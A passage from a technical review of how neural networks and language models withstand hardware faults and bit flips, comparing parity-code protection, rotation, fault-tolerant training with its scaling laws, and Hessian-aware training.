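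Each protected weight needs 7.3 parity bits, so at 40% coverage parity fills almost five of the eight bits in every carrier. Five stored bits can take 32 different values, so a carrier may have to move by about 16 steps. Rahaman and colleagues report that storing the parity did not affect the fault-free accuracy of their CIFAR networks, but the available space limits protection to about 48% of the model with three protected bits per weight and about 41% with four.

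### When the carriers also have faults

The main results assume that faults occur only in the protected layers and not in the carriers. This assumption helps because it keeps the parity correct and the rest of the model free of flipped bits. ResNet-18's 95.0% accuracy was therefore not measured with 6% of all its bits flipped.

At a bit-error rate of 12%, a group has more than 12 flips among its 48 protected bits, too many for the code to correct, about 0.4% of the time. If the 88 parity bits can flip too, the group has 136 exposed bits and an average of 16 flips, and the code fails about 84% of the time.

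Rahaman and colleagues also tested the case where the carriers suffer the same fault rate. At a 12% fault rate, ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8% without protection. This is surprisingly high given how often the code should fail, so it needs independent confirmation. Language models lost accuracy when some of the parity was inside the protected layers, where faults could affect it. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 77.9% to 51.9% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, at a 6% fault rate.

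It is reasonable to assume that the carriers are free of errors if the designer can put them in more reliable memory, or if only part of the memory runs at low voltage. The assumption is poor for radiation, which can strike anywhere. But if reliable memory is available, the designer could also store the critical weights there, and they would need no code.

The code can exactly restore protected bits that an attack has chosen to flip. Ten such flips reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score to 27.0%, and SANAI restored it to the original 71.0%. SANAI also restored the original score after more than a million flips, because this attack changes only sign bits. Each group of 12 weights has only 12 sign bits, which the code can always repair.

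An attacker who also flips other bits can exceed the limit. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, an attacker who knew how the code grouped neighbouring weights needed about 600 errors to match the damage that 26 flips caused without protection. When the key was used to scatter the weights, an attacker without it could not match that damage even with 1,300 errors.

Protection also depends on choosing the right layers. When Rahaman and colleagues ranked layers by the size of their weights, they missed the small attention layers that the attacks targeted, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection. In another test, they protected 10% of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. After 500 chosen bit flips, the code had repaired every protected group, but flips in the other 90% had reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

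### Choosing between spreading and guarding

The published results do not show which method is better, because SANAI's tests used bit-error rates up to several hundred times as high as those for Rotated Robustness but exposed only part of each model to errors.

| | Rotated Robustness | SANAI |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | no failure in 1,000 trials with 0.03% of bits flipped in all linear layers | little change in the larger models with 6% flipped in the protected layers only |
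| Chosen flips | 79 flips ruined the weakest model; most survived 100 | exact repair within the code's limit; no repair outside the protected layers |
| Memory | less than 0.6% more | no extra memory, but uses the low bits of carriers |
| Work while running | rotates activations for every token | checks and repairs weights after reading them |

SANAI's computing time depends on how often the device repairs its weights. Rahaman and colleagues designed a circuit that checks weights as the chip reads them and adds 0.41% to the chip's area. The circuit uses a weaker code than the software and only detects errors, so the software has to repair them. The device seldom needs these repairs if faults are rare, but at a bit-error rate of several percent, almost every group contains an error and the software has to repair nearly all of the protected weights.

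Rotation suits devices where sparse faults can occur in any linear layer and nobody can predict which weights they will affect. It needs no parity or error detection, but it leaves the errors in the model. An error-correcting code suits dense faults in a known part of the memory, because it removes all the errors as long as no group contains too many.

Guarding a small part of a model is less useful after rotation, because it works best when errors in that part cause most of the damage, and rotation deliberately spreads the damage over many more weights. A designer could instead rotate the linear layers and use a code to protect the few parameters that rotation does not cover, such as the quantisation scales and normalisation parameters.

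## Training language models under faults

Rewiring, rotation and error-correcting codes protect a model after training. Fault-tolerant training builds in protection while the model is learning, and in small image networks it helped far more than the choice of structure. *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) applied this approach to language models including Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Despite analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

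Fault-tolerance results for one model may not hold for a larger one, so in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of language models of different sizes under simulated faults, using 40,000 GPU-hours. They found that as models get larger, the share of their capacity lost to faults first grows and then shrinks.

### The simulated hardware

The simulated chip runs at a voltage too low for reliable arithmetic. The energy needed to switch a logic gate is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a tenth of the voltage needs a hundredth of the energy. The chip detects its own errors but does not correct them, so the model must tolerate them.

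A language model mostly computes long sums of products. The chip checks each sum after every four products by comparing remainders. Suppose it calculates 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. A small extra circuit does the same calculation using only remainders after division by 7. 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 and 2 × 7 leaves 0, so the total should leave 1, as 29 does. If a flipped bit turns 29 into 61, the remainder is 5 and the check fails. The chip discards the latest four products and continues from the previous subtotal, as if their weights were zero.

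An error of any size therefore becomes a missing contribution. This caps faulty values, as the worst-case theorem requires, whereas floating-point weights have no such cap. Detection needs little circuitry because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 3-bit remainder needs about 3²/12², or 6%, of the circuitry of a 12-bit multiplication. Correcting the errors in hardware could take more circuitry than the arithmetic itself.

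In the simulation, each group of four products drops out independently with probability p. A neuron with 512 inputs has 128 such groups and loses about six on average if p is 0.05. The program draws new faults for every text sequence at every pass, so the model cannot adapt to one fault pattern.

### The models

McCourt and colleagues built models with the design of Llama 2, an openly available transformer, in 16 sizes from 7.9 million to 930 million weights. They kept the proportions nearly constant so that the models differed mainly in size. They trained each size twice at each of 17 fault rates from 0 to 0.2, using a different random starting point each time.

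The amount of training text varied too. The ten smallest sizes received 10, 20, 80 or 320 tokens per weight, and the six largest received at most 20. Training the largest models on the remaining amounts would have taken about ten times as much computation as the whole experiment.

The measure of performance was the loss, the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

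### Effective capacity

McCourt and colleagues express the effect of faults as a share of the model. If a fault-trained model has N weights and a fault-free model (one trained and used without faults) needs η weights to reach the same loss, the effective capacity is η/N.

In an invented example, a fault-trained model with 400 million weights has the same loss as a fault-free one with 100 million, so its capacity is 25%. A fault-trained model with 800 million weights matches a fault-free one with 300 million, so its capacity is 37.5%. The larger model effectively loses more weights to the faults, 500 million instead of 300 million, but a smaller share of its total.

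### Why capacity falls and then recovers

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training text. The standard law adds three parts: a floor that no model can beat because text is never fully predictable, a part that shrinks as the model grows, and a part that shrinks with more text. McCourt and colleagues had to add one term, α2·n², to fit the fault-trained models:

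L = E + e^(α0 − α1·n − α2·n²) + e^(β0 − β1·d).

E is the loss floor, n is ln(N / 40 million), and d is ln(D / 40 million), where D is the number of training tokens. The coefficient α1 describes how quickly the loss falls with model size at 40 million weights, and α2 describes how much the fall speeds up in larger models. In the fit for fault-free models, α2 is zero.

As the fault rate rises, α1 shrinks and α2 grows. Small fault-trained models therefore gain less from extra weights than fault-free ones do, but large ones gain more, so capacity falls at first as models grow and then recovers.

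The table shows an invented example. The fault-free models have α1 = 0.30, and the fault-trained ones have α1 = 0.24 and α2 = 0.02. At 40 million weights, faults raise the size-dependent part of the loss by 16%. The middle columns show approximately how much that part falls when a model doubles in size.

| Weights | Gain from doubling, fault-free | Gain from doubling, fault-trained | Capacity η/N |
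|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 19% | 11% | 99% |
| 40 million | 19% | 15% | 61% |
| 180 million | 19% | 19% | 52% |
| 800 million | 19% | 22% | 61% |

With unlimited training text, setting the two losses equal and solving for η gives

ln(η/N) = −c0 − c1·n + c2·n²,

where c1 is 1 minus the ratio of the two values of α1, c2 is α2 divided by the fault-free α1, and c0 reflects the difference at 40 million weights. The lowest point is at n = c1/(2·c2), which in the example is 1.5, or about 180 million weights.

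The formula cannot hold at every size, because in the hypothetical case capacity would pass 100% at about 4 billion weights and reach 750% at 100 billion. A model on faulty hardware would then match a fault-free one several times its size. McCourt and colleagues expect the real curve to level off or fall again.

Part of the early decline may come from the experiment's design. The tables that turn tokens into activations and the final activations back into tokens had no faults, but N includes their weights. By the published proportions, these tables make up nearly half of the smallest model and about 2% of the largest, so the smallest models were partly shielded from faults. The shielding cannot explain the recovery, because the shielded share kept shrinking during it.

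The recovery is well supported within the tested range. The standard law systematically mispredicts the losses of the fault-trained models, but adding the extra term reduces the errors to about the size of the differences between repeated runs. McCourt and colleagues found the same recovery when they subtracted the estimated effect of limited training text from the raw losses. That check relies on the formula for text but not on the one for size.

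At high fault rates, α2 stops growing while α1 continues to fall. McCourt and colleagues interpret this to mean that models learn to compensate for more and more faults until there are too many to compensate for.

### The extra training text

Fault-trained models also learn more slowly from text, because β1 falls as the fault rate rises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that β1 is 0.40 without faults and 0.36 with them, with β0 unchanged. Training on 4 billion tokens under faults is then equivalent to training on about 2.5 billion without them, and 400 billion is equivalent to about 160 billion. Training under faults therefore takes 1.6 times as many tokens in the first case and 2.5 times as many in the second.

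The capacity curves assume unlimited text, so they leave out this penalty. A company with a fixed training budget would get less from a fault-trained model than its capacity suggests. But a widely used model is trained once and runs for a long time, so the savings from operating it could still exceed the extra cost of training.

### Models trained without faults

Ordinary models did badly on the same simulated hardware. McCourt and colleagues trained a 50-million-weight model on eight amounts of text, the largest about a hundred times the smallest, using eight random starting points for each amount. Training on more text always improved the predictions when there were no faults. It helped less when faults occurred during use, and above a certain fault rate it made the predictions worse.

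They suspect that longer training creates more super weights and outsized activations, and cite a study in which the number of such activations grew during training. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it in their own models.

They also separated the damage into a loss of confidence and a scrambling of the scores. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If two tokens score 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both scores gives 73% and 27%, which is less confident but keeps their order. Multiplying the scores by a constant can reverse this loss of confidence, but it can't repair scrambling, where faults have changed the scores in different directions.

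Ordinary models showed both kinds of damage as soon as faults appeared, and the damage was worse after training on more text. Fault-trained models changed very little until the fault rate in use exceeded the rate in training. A designer would therefore choose a training fault rate at least as high as the worst expected on the device, but not much higher, because a higher rate uses more of the model's capacity and requires more training text.

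Part of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the method, because McCourt and colleagues averaged each prediction over 1,000 fault patterns before measuring it. If the faults make a model assign high probability to different tokens on different passes, the average has low confidence even though each single prediction has high confidence.

### Repetition and good codes

McCourt and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that large models learn an efficient error-correcting code. They base this on a difference between two ways of protecting information.

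The simplest way to protect stored bits is to copy each one and take a majority vote. If each stored bit has a 10% chance of flipping and the whole message should be correct 99% of the time, a message of 1,000 bits needs 19 copies of every bit. A message of a million bits needs 31, because more votes can go wrong. The useful share of the memory falls from 5.3% to 3.2%, and it approaches zero as messages get longer.

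A "good" code instead makes each stored bit depend on many message bits, so that flipped bits can be corrected using the others. Its overhead is a fixed share of the total at any length. At the same 10% flip rate, the best possible codes need only about 1.9 stored bits per message bit for long messages, so more than half of the memory remains useful.

McCourt and colleagues reason that if language models relied on repetition to protect against faults, their capacity should fall steadily towards zero as the models grow. Capacity instead recovers, so they infer that the models use something closer to a good error-correcting code. They conjecture that below some threshold fault rate, capacity stays above a fixed positive value however large the model becomes. Zlokapa and colleagues proved that neural networks can compute reliably inside such codes, so this is possible in principle.

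But nobody has observed a code inside these models, and the capacity curve could have simpler explanations. Repetition becomes less efficient with length only if every bit of the message has to be right. A language model has no such requirement, because its loss is an average and many small errors barely affect it. If it kept three copies of every value at every size, its capacity could settle near a third without a good code.

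Ordinary averaging could also contribute to the recovery. The largest models were about six times as wide as the smallest, so each of their sums had about six times as many products. If no single product dominates, faults at a fixed rate cause smaller relative errors in longer sums, as in the earlier comparison of wide and narrow networks.

Researchers could look for an error-correcting code directly in the weights and activations that McCourt and colleagues have released. As a precedent, networks trained to navigate have developed patterns that resemble those of grid cells, the neurons whose code Zlokapa and colleagues used. The evidence would be convincing if researchers identified redundant values in a model, corrupted some of them and found that later layers restored the originals.

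### The loss floor and larger models

The conjecture about very large models also depends on E, the loss floor. McCourt and colleagues fixed E at 1.55 for all fault rates because the losses of even their largest models were too far above the floor for them to measure it. The size-dependent part of the loss was always at least about half of E.

Suppose that faults raised the loss floor to 1.60. No fault-trained model, however large, could then have a loss below 1.60, while a fault-free model of some finite size could reach it. No fault-trained model could outperform that fault-free model, so η would level off as N grew, and η/N would fall towards zero. If faults leave the floor unchanged, capacity could instead approach 100%.

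McCourt and colleagues repeated the fits with a floor of 1.85 and found little change in the coefficients other than α1. This does not settle whether faults change the floor, because both versions use the same floor with and without faults. However, a higher floor under faults cannot have created the measured recovery, because it would make the losses of large fault-trained models level off, and those losses fell faster than expected.

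A decisive test needs models of around 100 billion weights. McCourt and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10^8 GPU-hours, 2,500 times as many as they used. They suggest starting with simpler data, on which small models can get close to the lowest achievable loss, and gradually making it less predictable. If fault tolerance persisted at each step, the large experiment would be easier to justify.

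### From dropped products to flipped weights

The simulated faults occur in arithmetic, so the results apply only indirectly to errors in stored weights. If a weight flips in memory before the chip calculates its remainder, both calculations use the same wrong value and the check passes. The wrong weight then enters the sum at full size, which did not occur in training.

The designer could calculate the remainder earlier and store it with the weight. The check would then detect the flip, but it would do so every time the chip used that weight, so the same four products would be missing at every pass. In the experiment, an unlucky pattern of faults lasted only one sequence. If one pattern in a thousand ruins the output, the average loss is the same whether faults are permanent or change at every pass, but permanent faults make one device in a thousand useless, while changing faults spoil 0.1%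 of the sequences on every device.

The simulation also assumes that the chip detects every error. A check based on division by 7 detects any single flipped bit in a sum, because a flip changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7. But the check misses errors that are multiples of 7, which make up about one in seven large random errors.

The token tables, normalisation and activation functions had no faults, because McCourt and colleagues assume that separate, reliable hardware handles them. In large models these components account for less than 1% of the calculations, so making them reliable need not use much energy. In a device whose whole memory is unreliable, however, their weights would also be exposed to faults.

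The hardware does not exist yet. A companion study, *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (McCourt, Fiete and colleagues, 2026), simulated logic gates at roughly 80 to 130 millivolts, compared with about one volt in today's processors. At these voltages, small manufacturing differences leave many gates permanently unable to restore a weakened signal. Such a gate passes on a slightly weaker signal instead of a fixed wrong value, and the next working gate can usually restore it. At the lowest voltage, a wrong result required a cluster of about eight failed gates. If 1% of the gates fail, the chance that eight particular gates all fail is 10^−16.

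That result concerns permanent defects, whereas the language models trained under faults that changed at every pass, as errors from heat and timing do. For those temporary errors, the circuit study proposes error-correcting codes designed for matrix arithmetic. It estimates that energy use could fall by a factor of 10 to 100 if the remaining problems are solved, including current leaking through idle transistors.

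### Why this differs from ordinary dropout

Dropout, a method similar to training under faults, raised the number of targeted bit flips an attacker needed by only 4%. Nazari and colleagues point out that dropout is inactive once training ends. It prepares a network for missing neurons, whereas the attack changes the weights. McCourt and colleagues used the same kind of fault in training and testing, so the benefit they found does not conflict with dropout's small effect.

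Training also discourages single points of failure more strongly at higher fault rates. Suppose that losing one group of products raises the loss by 5. If the group drops out in 20% of passes, the faults add 1.0 to the average loss, which strongly favours spreading the group's work over other groups. If it drops out in only 0.1% of passes, they add 0.005, and training may improve fault-free predictions instead of reducing the reliance on that group.

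Training with even a high fault rate prepares a model only for typical combinations of faults. At a fault rate of 20%, the chance that 20 particular groups all drop out on the same pass is about 10^−14. Training almost certainly never includes that case, but an attacker can choose those 20 groups. McCourt and colleagues did not test targeted faults, so their results do not show that a fault-trained model would resist them better than one trained with dropout.

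### Lowering the sensitivity to weight changes

Hessian-aware training seeks weights at which any kind of change does little harm, without simulating faults. Pranto, Kim and colleagues introduced the method and tested it on image networks in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025). Their journal version is *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (2026).

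When training has settled, a small error δ in one weight raises the network's loss by about half the curvature times δ². Halving the curvature therefore halves the harm. The Hessian, which FKeras used to rank bits, contains these curvatures on its diagonal, and their sum is the trace. Pranto and colleagues add an estimate of the trace to the quantity that training minimises:

total = ordinary loss + α × trace.

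The program estimates the trace of the Hessian H without calculating the whole matrix. It fills a list v with random values of +1 and −1 and calculates vᵀHv, whose average over all such lists equals the trace. For example, if a network has two weights and its Hessian has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 2), the list (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 4. Their average is 6, which equals the sum of the diagonal, 4 + 2.

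Using every direction of curvature made training unstable and too slow, so Pranto and colleagues use the 50 steepest. They also apply the penalty only when the curvature is higher than a previous reference value.

The result was measured by counting erratic weights, which are weights where a single flipped bit reduces accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. All the weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers.

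| Network and task | Erratic weights, ordinary training | Erratic weights, Hessian-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| small network, MNIST | 48.3% | 38.8% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 38.3% | 32.3% |
| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet | 43.7% | 36.8% |

For ResNet-50, Pranto and colleagues report 43.4% and 36.6%, but the table gives the lower values calculated from their own weight counts. The number of bits that, when flipped, destroy at least 90% of the accuracy fell by 20 to 50%.

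Hessian-aware training left a third of the weights as single points of failure, so it does not replace a safer number format. In the two MNIST networks, more than 90% of the harmful flips hit the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit changes a weight too much for curvature to predict the damage, so the method must help against these flips indirectly. The choice of training algorithm may contribute, because the ordinary and Hessian-aware networks used different algorithms.

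Hessian-aware training improved resistance to bit flips chosen by an attacker more than dropout did. Under the attack and settings of Rakin and colleagues, it raised the number of flips needed to reduce ImageNet accuracy to 0.1% from 13 to 31 for ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 for ResNet-50. However, 31 flips are still very few among 93 million bits.

Other methods that reduce curvature did not have the same effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep a low loss under small worst-case changes to its weights, left 48.6% of the weights in the small MNIST network erratic, compared with 48.3% after ordinary training. It may be more useful when errors are smaller. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) studies both sharpness-aware minimisation and training under random weight changes for low-power hardware that randomly corrupts weights.

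Calculating the curvature increased the time for one round of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 36 seconds to 342. For ResNet-50, Pranto and colleagues started from a trained network and applied the penalty only to the last layer, which lengthened each round by 19%. Accuracy without faults fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Applying it to the last four layers would have more than doubled the time.

The method was not tested on language models. If it slowed the training of a billion-weight model as much as it slowed ResNet-18, the 83 GPU-hours in the earlier example would become almost 800. Penalising only the last layer would avoid most of the extra computation, but it could miss critical weights near the start of a language model, as could guarding only the last layers.
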